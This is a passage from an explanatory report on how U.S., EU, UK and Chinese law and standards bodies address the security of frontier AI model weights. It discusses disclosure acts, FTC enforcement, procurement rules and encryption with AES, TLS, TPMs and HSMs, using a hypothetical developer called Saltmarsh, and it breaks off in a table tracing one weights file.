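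In September, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the FTC was investigating both companies amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) then reported that the FTC had demanded documents from both. According to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Curi's article, the agency sent the demands on 14 October. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and documents on privacy policies.

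That combination fits a deception inquiry, because investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what it did. An earlier FTC demand to OpenAI followed a similar pattern. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms* notes that demand's clear focus on advertising and marketing claims. The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence, sometimes before a lawsuit, and they do not accuse the company of anything.

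Deception law probably protects customers' data better than it protects weights. If Saltmarsh tells insurers that its staff cannot read their prompts, but its support team reads them every day, the statement is false and insurers plainly care about it. A false statement about who can copy the weights is harder to bring under Section 5, because insurers buy Saltmarsh's service for its answers, which would not get worse if a thief copied the model. The FTC would have to argue that customers choose a supplier partly for its security in general, which is plausible for banks and hospitals but less so for someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot.

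The FTC can also act against a practice as unfair, even if the company made no promise, when the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. This power comes closer to requiring companies to be secure, and the FTC has used it against companies that lost customers' payment details. But it again requires injury to consumers, so it is poorly suited to cases of stolen weights. In either kind of case, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. It obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

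### A weak plan, faithfully kept

The disclosure approach works least well when a company commits to little and does what it said it would. Suppose Saltmarsh has retrained its assistant on 40 trillion tokens, which takes it past 10²⁶ operations, and earned $800 million last year. It states in its framework that it encrypts stored weights, engineers log in with a password, and a manager reviews the list of people with access once a year. It does all of this, but a criminal tricks an engineer into revealing her password, logs in as her and copies the weights.

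California's attorney general would have almost no grounds to sue Saltmarsh, because it wrote a framework, covered every required topic, followed the framework and made no false statement about it. In New York, Saltmarsh could be in breach because three sentences on security may not amount to a description "in detail". It could fix that by describing the same three measures at greater length, without adding any new ones. The FTC would have a deception case only if the company had overstated its security elsewhere, for instance by advertising "industry-leading security" to customers who relied on it.

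If Saltmarsh had promised the two-person rule and broken it once, it would have faced a penalty of up to $1 million, even though its weights would have been much safer. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the company to promise in general terms and do more than it promises. Following that advice makes published plans less useful to readers.

Other pressures discourage weak frameworks. Large customers ask about security before they sign, journalists compare companies' frameworks, and few developers want to be known for the weakest. If Saltmarsh sells its assistant in Europe, the AI Office can find the same three measures inadequate, whatever its American framework contains. The acts also leave other law in place, so someone harmed by the stolen model might still sue Saltmarsh for negligence, though proving that the theft caused the harm would be difficult.

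### Why legislators chose disclosure

California and New York both came close to requiring developers to be secure. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to put reasonable cybersecurity protections in place before they began training a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group, whose report led to SB 53, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with a reasonableness standard, then repealed it and substituted text close to California's.

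The usual argument for disclosure is flexibility. Attacks and defences change faster than statutes, so a legislature that required a particular kind of login in 2025 might find by 2027 that it had chosen the wrong one, while a developer can revise its own plan in a month. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company also needs different safeguards from one that owns its data centres. Published plans also let officials see what good companies do before they require any of it.

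A requirement that developers follow their own security plans sounds weaker than one for "reasonable security", but it is easier to enforce because the regulator doesn't have to prove what was reasonable. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, to run a reasonable security programme. The court found the order too vague to enforce because it didn't specify what such a programme had to include. If a developer's plan says two people will approve each copy of the weights, a regulator can easily check that against the logs.

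Security staff worry that a public plan could help attackers. The acts address this by letting a developer redact whatever it must to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, provided that it describes what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keeps the full text for five years. General statements carry fairly little risk. Good encryption stays secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key, so Saltmarsh can state that it encrypts its weights at little risk, though naming the server that holds the keys could do it serious harm.

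A company often has good reason to redact the useful details. A reader of the public version may learn only that Saltmarsh "restricts access to authorised personnel", which could mean five people or five hundred. Outsiders then cannot tell a strong plan from a weak one, which makes pressure from customers and journalists much less effective.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, raises a different objection. It contrasts the Californian act with New York's original text, which would have required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections and given the state recourse against those that did not. The group also wants federal agencies to be able to set standards, including minimum safety measures, based on what the industry already does. This would keep some of the flexibility, since an agency can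 revise a standard more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

California's legislature seems to have understood the limits of its approach. In the findings at the start of SB 53, it says that it intends to create more transparency, but that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". The operative clauses do not make due care a duty. New York has left itself more room to expand disclosure. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can write further rules on reporting and publication, and may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. These powers would let the office demand more information about Saltmarsh's three measures, but they probably would not let it require Saltmarsh to adopt a fourth.

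### The export rule that Washington withdrew

The federal government briefly had security conditions specifically for model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Most of this export rule concerned advanced chips, but it also put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on the list of controlled goods, the first time any model weights had been listed. Weights that anyone could download were exempt.

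A developer would have needed a licence or an exemption to place such weights on a server abroad. The rule exempted companies from the United States and close allies if they met security requirements where they stored the weights. Data centre operators that wanted standing permission to import large numbers of chips faced a longer list of requirements, covering computer security, physical security and staff.

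This rule required companies to be secure. A company whose protection fell short could not lawfully export the file, even if it had described its shortcomings honestly. But the duty applied only to exports. If Saltmarsh kept its weights in Ohio, the rule would not have governed how it protected them there, even though a foreign thief could still have reached them over the internet.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements would have applied, Donald Trump's administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. These objections mostly concerned the limits on chips, but the conditions for weights were part of the same rule and were dropped too.

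### Security as a condition of defence contracts

Congress addressed AI security through defence procurement in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, the yearly defence policy law, which Trump signed in December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security requirements for the AI it acquires, and then add them to its procurement rules. The section applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such AI for the department, and it expressly covers the parameters of trained models. The framework must address insider threats, supply chain risks, tampering and theft, and reserve the strictest protection for the most sensitive systems, with highly capable state attackers in mind.

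The section binds contractors only once the department puts the requirements into a contract. The requirements can then be stricter in practice than anything in the state acts, because the department sets the level of security and can take its business elsewhere. Contractors also have a strong reason to be truthful. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly misstates its compliance to get paid can owe three times what the government lost, and the Justice Department has used that law against contractors that exaggerated their cybersecurity.

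Section 1513 covers hosting firms, which the state acts leave out. But it places no duty on a developer without defence contracts, and a contractor's duty covers only the AI that the department acquires. If Saltmarsh sells the department this year's assistant, the requirements probably don't cover next year's unfinished model. That model would benefit from them only to the extent that Saltmarsh keeps it on the same well-guarded systems as the assistant, which it might do to save money.

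### The bills before Congress

In late 2026 members of Congress were discussing three serious proposals for frontier developers, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in force. They mainly address what a model can do, so most of their effect on the security of weights would depend on how the regulator used its powers.

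The FRONTIER Act would change least. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the requirements in the July 2026 version, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Its security requirements would therefore resemble those of the state acts, and Saltmarsh's weak plan might well remain legal.

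Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before they release an advanced model. The regulator could refuse a company that had protected its weights badly, and a delayed launch would worry a developer far more than a $1 million fine. But approval comes late for preventing theft, because a thief can take the weights while staff are still testing the model.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Before a model's release, the evaluators could see how many people can copy its weights, which a redacted security plan may omit. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions of their models against third parties. That liability is poorly suited to theft, because a stolen model that helps a criminal is doing what its user intends.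 Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

An earlier Senate draft came closer to requiring developers to be secure. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and the theft of a dangerous model is foreseeable. A court could then consider whether a password and a yearly review were enough, which no court can do under the state acts. But the draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so it might have replaced developers' precise duty to keep their published promises with a broader one that courts would have had to define case by case.

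## Standards and government guidance

Laws that require "adequate" or "reasonable" security leave developers and courts to work out what that involves. Standards bodies and government agencies have written much of the detail, mostly in documents that developers are not legally required to follow.

The most prominent European example is EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (December 2025). ETSI is one of three standards organisations that the EU recognises. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A developer that ignores a "shall" cannot truthfully claim to meet the standard, but it has not broken any law. The standard was developed from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which defines "shall" as "a requirement for the voluntary Code".

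### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

A standard most often becomes binding through a contract. If an insurer makes conformity with EN 304 223 a term of its agreement with Saltmarsh, the insurer can enforce each "shall" in the standard as a contractual promise. AI Standards Hub, a British programme that promotes AI standards, lists supplier requirements and procurement among the uses of EN 304 223. The standard encourages this by requiring developers to check the security of any outside provider they work with and recommending that they ensure the provider adheres to the standard too. A government procurement rule can have the same effect on every company that wants to bid.

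Customers rarely want to inspect every supplier themselves, so they often ask for a certificate from an independent auditor. The auditor needs an agreed way to test each provision of a standard. ETSI's method for EN 304 223 is TS 104 216. It was still in development when the standard came out, according to Wired-Gov, a site that republishes British government news.

Legislators can also turn a standard into law, as Britain did for internet-connected consumer devices such as cameras and doorbells. The government published a voluntary code in 2018, ETSI made it a European standard in 2020, and since April 2024 a British statute has made versions of three of its provisions compulsory, including a ban on universal default passwords. The AI code has so far gone through the first two steps.

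A company can also make a standard binding on itself. If Saltmarsh were large enough to be covered by the American state acts and wrote in its published framework that it follows EN 304 223, departing from the standard could violate state law.

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. A published standard is evidence of what careful companies do, but it does not settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, tug owners lost barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned them about. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the appeals court held these owners liable because radios were cheap and obviously useful. A developer that met a weak standard could likewise lose if it had left out a cheap and obviously useful safeguard.

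A 2018 Ohio statute gives standards more weight. A company has a defence to some data breach claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The defence concerns personal information, so it might help Saltmarsh if claim files leaked, but not if model weights were stolen.

National standards bodies had to adopt EN 304 223, a European Standard, by 30 September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own, but that obligation does not extend to developers. The entry for the Estonian version, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. EN 304 223 is therefore not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, and a developer that meets it gains no presumption of conformity.

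### Thirteen principles and five roles

The UK government consulted on its plan in the summer of 2024, and 80% of respondents endorsed it. The government published the code in January 2025, intending to use it as the basis for a global standard at ETSI. ETSI issued the text as a technical specification that April and adopted it as a European Standard in December. ETSI's text is nearly identical to the UK code, and its definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code".

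| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks; 2. Design for security as well as function and performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
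| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Each principle contains several provisions, most of which name the roles that must carry them out. Developers create or adapt a model. System operators build it into their infrastructure and run it. Data custodians control permissions for the data. End-users use the system, and affected entities are people and technologies that it affects only indirectly.

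One organisation can have several roles. Saltmarsh is a developer because it trains its models, a system operator because it serves them, and the data custodian of its claim files. An insurer that builds Saltmarsh's API into its own software is a system operator, and its claims adjusters are end-users.

A hosting firm that runs other companies' models under contract also counts as a system operator, so the standard covers a business that the American state acts leave out. But the provision on confidential weights applies only to developers. Hosts have a vaguer duty to have processes and tools to "secure their assets". Developers should make sure their cloud contracts support compliance.

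Principle 6 contains most of the provisions on access. Developers and system operators must evaluate their access control frameworks and identify appropriate measures to secure APIs, models, data and training pipelines. Developers must also create dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical controls that ensure separation and least privilege. Other provisions cover sensitive data, recovery plans and attacks through APIs.

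### Proportionate protections for weights

The standard requires developers to put "proportionate protections in place" where model weights "could be confidential". None of its provisions mentions encryption. It also does not include a scale for judging what is proportionate, such as RAND's security levels, or specify which attackers the protections should stop.

Principle 3 helps a little by requiring a developer to analyse the threats to its systems and manage the risks. An auditor could ask whether Saltmarsh's protections match its own analysis. The requirement resembles the Security Goal in the EU's Code of Practice, except that no regulator receives the analysis.

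Suppose Saltmarsh keeps an unencrypted copy of its weights on an offline machine in a locked vault. It could reasonably argue that this is proportionate. If it kept the same file in a cloud account that 200 employees could open, an auditor would probably object. The auditor would have to base the objection on the threats to the weights, because the standard does not specify a technique that Saltmarsh failed to use.

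### What a published hash proves

The standard's one explicit cryptographic requirement concerns components that a developer shares. Developers must release cryptographic hashes of these so that recipients can verify their authenticity. A hash function H turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string called a digest:

d = H(file)

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit digest whether the file is a one-page letter or a terabyte of model weights. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single parameter gives a completely different one. Finding another file that matches a given digest would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

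Suppose Saltmarsh licenses a small claims model to a hospital group and publishes the model's digest. The hospital's staff compute the digest of the file they received and compare it with the published one. If the two match, the file was almost certainly not corrupted or altered after Saltmarsh hashed it.

This check shows that the file is intact, but it confirms the file's origin only if the hospital got the digest from a source it can trust. An attacker who controls Saltmarsh's download page can replace both the model and the digest, and the two will match. A digital signature, which the standard does not require, deals with this problem. Saltmarsh signs the digest with a private key that it keeps elsewhere, and the hospital checks the signature with the matching public key.

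A hash also doesn't measure the model's quality. If someone poisoned the training data before Saltmarsh computed the hash, the hospital's copy will match and still malfunction. Customers who use a model only through an API cannot check the hash, since they never receive the file.

Hashes do not prevent theft either. A stolen copy has the same digest as the original, so a buyer on a criminal forum could use the published digest to confirm that it is genuine. Saltmarsh could search for the digest to find exact copies online, but a thief can defeat that search by changing one number in the file.

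### Encryption in ETSI's other documents

ETSI's guide TR 104 128, from May 2025, adds encryption only as an example. For each provision, ETSI suggests measures for four imaginary cases: a chatbot, a fraud detection system, a commercial language model provider and a small organisation that releases its model openly.

For sensitive data in general, the guide suggests encryption at rest and in transit. Some of its examples name AES-256 (an encryption method with a 256-bit key) and TLS 1.3 (a protocol that protects data crossing a network). The commercial provider encrypts its "model artifacts" and training datasets. The entry for confidential weights refers back to these measures, which also include multi-factor authentication, least privilege and alerts for unusual access. It does not suggest encrypting weights while a processor uses them.

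A developer can meet the standard without following any of these examples, because the standard lists the guide among references that "are not required for conformance". The guide also does not explain how to verify that a developer conforms.

In May 2026, ETSI published more specific requirements for the computers that AI systems run on. *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) is for designers of platforms in data centres and smaller local sites. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, its security services include encryption, separate keys for each customer, and decryption tied to particular hardware. The specification also prohibits remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts. Saltmarsh could satisfy EN 304 223 without such a platform, but it could require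 one when it rents servers.

### NIST's profile and overlays

American work on standards centres on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Its Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of outcomes for any organisation to aim for, such as protecting stored data. A community profile applies that list to a particular field.

In their draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) give each outcome a priority from 1 (highest) to 3. For securing AI systems, they give data at rest priority 1 and data in transit priority 3. They mention encryption only in passing, noting that the remedies for attacks on stored data are the same as for other software. For both outcomes, they write that "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

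Data in use also has priority 1, but there the draft mainly addresses the risk that a model may reveal sensitive information in its answers. It does not discuss the weights held unencrypted in a processor's memory, but it refers readers to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, several of which cover cryptography.

In April 2026, at the first of its *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), NIST put the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" up for discussion. The phrase is useful to a bank with a hundred security engineers, but a start-up with twelve employees may not know which practices it means. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that participants at an earlier workshop had raised ideas for more specific guidance.

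The profile is still a preliminary draft. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026, but in mid-November its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments".

"SI" stands for "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", and in October NIST changed the name of its other main project on the subject to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). Documents NIST had already issued keep their old wording.

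An overlay selects controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue and adapts them to a particular use. Federal agencies must already use this catalogue for their own systems, so an overlay could affect them and their contractors more directly than the profile would. NIST (2026) outlined five volumes that January.

| Volume | Subject | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology | Outline |
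| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Annotated outline with sample controls |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Planned |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | Planned |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents | Planned |

NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and, if resources allowed, to finish the series in 2027. In October the project page still had only the outline. The volume for developers, which matters most for preventing the theft of model weights, is therefore at least two steps from completion.

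The sample controls for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify, give some idea of what developers might eventually get. Under least privilege, an organisation would consider giving each training pipeline, inference service and monitoring program its own identity, and would restrict each one to particular datasets and model files. NIST also selected a control on preventing exfiltration that is not in SP 800-53's "moderate" baseline, the set of controls for systems whose compromise would do serious but not severe harm.

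NIST assumes that an organisation already has the moderate baseline of security controls in place, which includes cryptographic protection for stored information. But the organisation decides which information that control covers. A developer that listed its customer records but forgot its model weights could satisfy the wording of the control while leaving the weights unencrypted. An overlay for developers could prevent this by naming weights in the control.

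### Guidance from the security agencies

The clearest official advice on encrypting weights is in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries issued in April 2024. The guidance advises organisations to encrypt sensitive AI information at rest, such as model weights, outputs and logs, and to store the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can use keys without releasing them. It also recommends the latest version of TLS for data in transit.

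They also recommend phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, for example with a hardware token that does not work on a fake login page. The criminal who tricked a Saltmarsh engineer into revealing her password could not have logged in as her if Saltmarsh had followed this advice.

The guidance is voluntary and is written for organisations that deploy AI systems built by someone else. It suits a hospital that runs a licensed model on its own servers better than a training cluster where hundreds of researchers copy and modify weights every day. The basic measures are still sound for developers, and ETSI's guide borrows one of them, isolating weights in a dedicated part of the network.

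### International standards and industry catalogues

ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known international standard for information security, and companies can obtain certificates for it. One of the 93 controls in its annex requires rules for the effective use of cryptography, including key management. Others cover access rights and authentication. A company selects controls through a risk assessment and must justify those it leaves out.

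The company also defines which parts of its business the certificate covers. Saltmarsh could get a certificate for its customer support systems and leave out its training cluster, so a customer who cares about the security of the model weights should read the scope as well as the certificate.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a certifiable standard for managing AI, with controls on subjects such as impact assessment, data quality and suppliers. None of its listed controls is specifically about encryption. ISO/IEC 27090, which was still a draft in 2025, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It contains recommendations rather than requirements, so auditors could not certify an organisation against it alone.

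Security engineers also use industry catalogues, which tend to be more concrete. OWASP's guidance includes encryption among its measures for training data and parameters. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue that pairs techniques for attacking AI with mitigations. These include encrypting sensitive information, such as models, and controlling access to models and data at rest.

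The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has an AI Controls Matrix with 18 domains, one of which covers cryptography, encryption and key management. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives advice for companies that train models.

| Document | Kind | Does it name encryption? |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | No, only hashes of shared components |
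| ETSI TR 104 128 | Guide | Yes, as an example |
| Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues | Preliminary draft | In passing, with references to cryptographic controls |
| SP 800-53 overlays, by NIST | Outline | Indirectly, through the assumed baseline |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Government guidance | Yes, for weights specifically |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Certifiable standard | Yes, but the company decides where to use it |
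| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable standard | Not in its listed controls |
| OWASP, MITRE ATLAS | Industry catalogues | Yes |
| AI Controls Matrix, by the Cloud Security Alliance | Industry catalogue | Yes, as a domain of its own |

The documents with the most specific advice on model weights are less likely to bind a developer than the standards are, because certificates and contracts tend to rely on the standards.

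### A recommended standard that controls entry to a market

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. The standard developed from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024.

Both mainly cover a model's training data and output. Under the 2024 document, a provider must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. The provider must also test the model on 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. These checks are for content such as incitement against the state, discrimination and infringement of others' rights.

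The requirements on system security are fewer and more general. A provider must separate the training environment from the one that serves users, to prevent data leaks and improper access. It must monitor inputs for attacks, regularly audit the code and development frameworks it uses, and keep backups of data and models. The 2024 document does not require providers to encrypt their weights.

A recommended standard matters in China because it affects registration. Under rules from 2023, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. Officials look for an assessment that follows the standard, so a provider that ignores it is unlikely to launch. If Saltmarsh applied to offer its assistant there, a poor score on the test questions could block the launch, but unencrypted weights probably would not.

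### General wording or named techniques

Numerical requirements like those in the Chinese document are much easier to enforce than a general aim, because inspectors with the same 1,000 answers should reach similar scores. Auditors applying EN 304 223's "proportionate protections" to the same company could disagree entirely and each defend the result, so a customer cannot tell from a certificate how demanding the auditor was.

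A standard stays current longer if it doesn't name specific algorithms. A standard from the late 1990s might sensibly have named MD5, then a popular hash function. In 2004 researchers showed how to produce two different files with the same MD5 digest, and a company that still followed such a standard would have been using an insecure function. EN 304 223 requires only "cryptographic hashes", so developers can move to better functions without an amendment. But a developer could also publish MD5 digests today and claim to comply.

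Broad wording also lets the same thirteen principles apply to a laboratory with its own data centres, a shop that adds a chatbot to its website and a group that publishes its model weights. Requiring all of them to keep encryption keys in a hardware security module would make sense for the laboratory but be pointless for the group, which has no secret weights to protect.

Naming a technique does not guarantee protection. Saltmarsh could pass a test for encryption while letting every employee's account decrypt the weights. A useful test would also have to cover who can use the key, which is harder to reduce to a checklist.

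ETSI's standard for consumer devices sets outcomes and lets manufacturers choose their methods, while a separate specification explains how to test a product, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency said the specification makes test results comparable.

The same division would suit model weights. The standard could keep "proportionate protections", and the test method could name encryption at rest, tightly restricted keys and phishing-resistant logins as the normal way to provide them. Developers could use an alternative if they showed it worked as well, much as the EU's Code of Practice allows. Testers could revise the list when a technique failed, without reopening the standard. How much EN 304 223 requires of developers in practice will therefore depend heavily on how specific TS 104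 216 is about weights.

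## Encrypting stored and transmitted weights

Appendix 4.2 of the EU's Code of Practice is one of the few official texts that specify how strongly a developer should encrypt its weights and where it should keep the keys. Point 3 covers weights in storage and transport, and point 4 covers weights when a program decrypts them. The requirements depend on how companies encrypt large files, usually with two keys.

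### The cipher and its keys

Companies normally encrypt large files with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to scramble and unscramble data. The most widely used is AES, and AES-256 is the version with a 256-bit key. It splits data into blocks of 16 bytes and puts each block through 14 rounds. In a typical round, it replaces every byte with another from a fixed table, mixes the bytes together, and combines the result with numbers derived from the key.

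The one-terabyte weights file of Saltmarsh's assistant contains 62.5 billion such blocks. If a program encrypted each block separately, identical blocks would give identical results, and patterns in the file would show through. A common solution is to encrypt a counter and combine the output with the file:

cᵢ = pᵢ ⊕ E(K, nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is block i of the file, cᵢ is its encrypted form, E is AES, K is the key, and nᵢ is a counter value that must never repeat under the same key. ⊕ means flipping each bit of pᵢ where the matching bit of E(K, nᵢ) is 1, and doing this again restores pᵢ. GCM, a popular form of this method, also produces a short tag that lets anyone with the key detect changes to the file. A single processor core can encrypt a few gigabytes a second, so the whole file takes several minutes, which is rarely a good reason to leave weights unencrypted.

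The key K is only 32 bytes long. Anyone who found it next to the file could read the weights, so the company encrypts K as well, using a master key M:

C = E(K, weights)

W = E(M, K)

A developer can encrypt model weights with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a second key. Engineers call the encrypted data key a wrapped key, and the developer can store it with the encrypted weights. A program that needs the weights sends the wrapped key to a key service, which checks that the program has permission, decrypts the data key and returns it.

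Wrapping lets Saltmarsh replace its master key, M, by re-encrypting 32 bytes instead of a terabyte, although a thief who already has K can still decrypt the weights. Wrapping also makes deletion easier, because destroying M and every readable copy of K makes all the encrypted copies of the weights useless, including forgotten backups. This matters because the Code requires signatories to protect a model until they publish its parameters or securely delete them.

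Saltmarsh can keep M in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) or a hardware security module (HSM). A TPM is a small security component, often a separate chip, that belongs to one computer. Saltmarsh can set it to release a key only if that computer has started with the expected software, so a thief who moves the disk to another machine cannot decrypt it. An HSM can serve many computers over a network, and companies can copy its keys to a second HSM in case the first fails.

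### Sending the file with TLS

Saltmarsh would normally use TLS to send weights to another data centre. The two machines begin with a handshake that uses public-key cryptography to give them a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot work out. The receiving server also signs part of the exchange to prove its identity, and Saltmarsh can require the sender to do the same. Both machines derive symmetric keys from the secret and use them to encrypt the data, often with AES.

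TLS protects the file only between the two ends of the connection. If Saltmarsh sends unencrypted weights over TLS, the receiving program gets weights it can read. If Saltmarsh sends the encrypted file C, the file has two layers of encryption in transit, and the receiver still needs the key K to read the weights.

### What the Code's wording leaves open

Point 3 of the appendix to the European Commission's Code lists keeping parameters "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate", with "at least 256-bit security" and the keys stored on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Under point 4, parameters should be "only decrypted for legitimate use to non-persistent memory". As elsewhere in the appendix, a signatory may use another measure that achieves the same objective, in this case preventing unauthorised access to the weights.

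"As appropriate" weakens "always", and it is unclear from the grammar whether it applies to storage alone or to transport too. Under the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, which limits this freedom. Since companies routinely encrypt stored files, Saltmarsh would struggle to defend an unencrypted backup. It could more easily defend leaving the links inside its training cluster unencrypted, because thousands of chips constantly exchange numbers over them and encryption might slow them down. That may be appropriate in a locked building that Saltmarsh controls, but less so in a data centre it shares with other companies.

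For symmetric ciphers, the 256-bit figure clearly includes AES-256 and excludes AES-128. TLS 1.3, the current version, allows both, so Saltmarsh would have to set its servers to refuse AES-128. It is less clear whether the figure also covers the handshake. By NIST's estimates, a key for RSA, an old and common public-key method, would need 15,360 bits to match AES-256, and many handshakes offer only about 128 bits of security.

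No conventional computer could make 2¹²⁸ guesses, so the strict reading would add little protection against today's attackers. The better argument for 256 bits is that an attacker with a quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm, a search method, to find a key in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps. That would be 2¹²⁸ steps for AES-256 but only 2⁶⁴ for AES-128.

Point 4 does not define "legitimate use". Serving customers clearly counts, but whether an engineer who decrypts the weights to try out an idea is making legitimate use of them depends on the company's own access rules. The company therefore decides how strict the term is.

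Non-persistent memory, such as a computer's main memory, loses its contents when the power goes off. But an operating system may copy parts of main memory to disk when memory runs short or a program crashes. Some operators also keep an unencrypted copy of the weights on a server's local drive so that the server can restart quickly. Saltmarsh would have to prevent these copies or encrypt them. The Code doesn't limit how long decrypted weights can stay in memory, so a developer can keep them there for months and still comply with point 4. Point 5 covers protecting them while they are there.

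### One module and thousands of machines

A TPM suits a laptop or a single server better than a training cluster. Suppose Saltmarsh has 4,000 machines and keeps its master key in the TPM of one of them. If unwrapping the data key takes half a second for each machine, the last one waits more than half an hour after a restart. A fault in the machine holding the master key could also destroy the only copy, leaving every backup unreadable.

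Saltmarsh could instead wrap K separately for the TPM in each machine. It would then have to track 4,000 wrapped keys and create a new one whenever it replaced a machine. The backups would still need a key stored somewhere else, in case a fire destroyed the cluster and its TPMs.

The more practical design is to keep the master key in a group of HSMs and use each machine's TPM to prove which software the machine has started. The key service checks that proof before it releases K. The American security agencies' 2024 guidance on deploying AI also recommends HSMs. This design probably achieves the Code's objective better than the listed measure, but it keeps the master key in HSMs rather than a TPM, so a careful signatory would describe it in its Model Report as an alternative and justify it.

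The two parts of point 3 can conflict if taken literally. A common default setting for TPMs protects the keys they store with 2,048-bit RSA and 128-bit AES. A developer who follows the advice to use a TPM could therefore fall short of 256-bit security.

### The path of one file

Suppose Saltmarsh finishes training its assistant, backs up the weights, and sends them to an inference server it rents in another city. Saltmarsh encrypts the file before storing it and keeps the master key in a hardware security module (HSM).

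| Stage | Form of the weights | Who could read them there |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Readable in memory | The training program, the machines' administrators, and anyone who takes over their accounts |
| Shared storage | Encrypted with K | People and programs that the key service allows to unwrap K |
| Backup at another site | Encrypted with K, stored with W | The same people and programs; the backup firm's staff see only C and W |
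| Conversion to the format for serving | Readable in one machine's memory | The conversion program, the engineer who runs it, and the machine's administrators |
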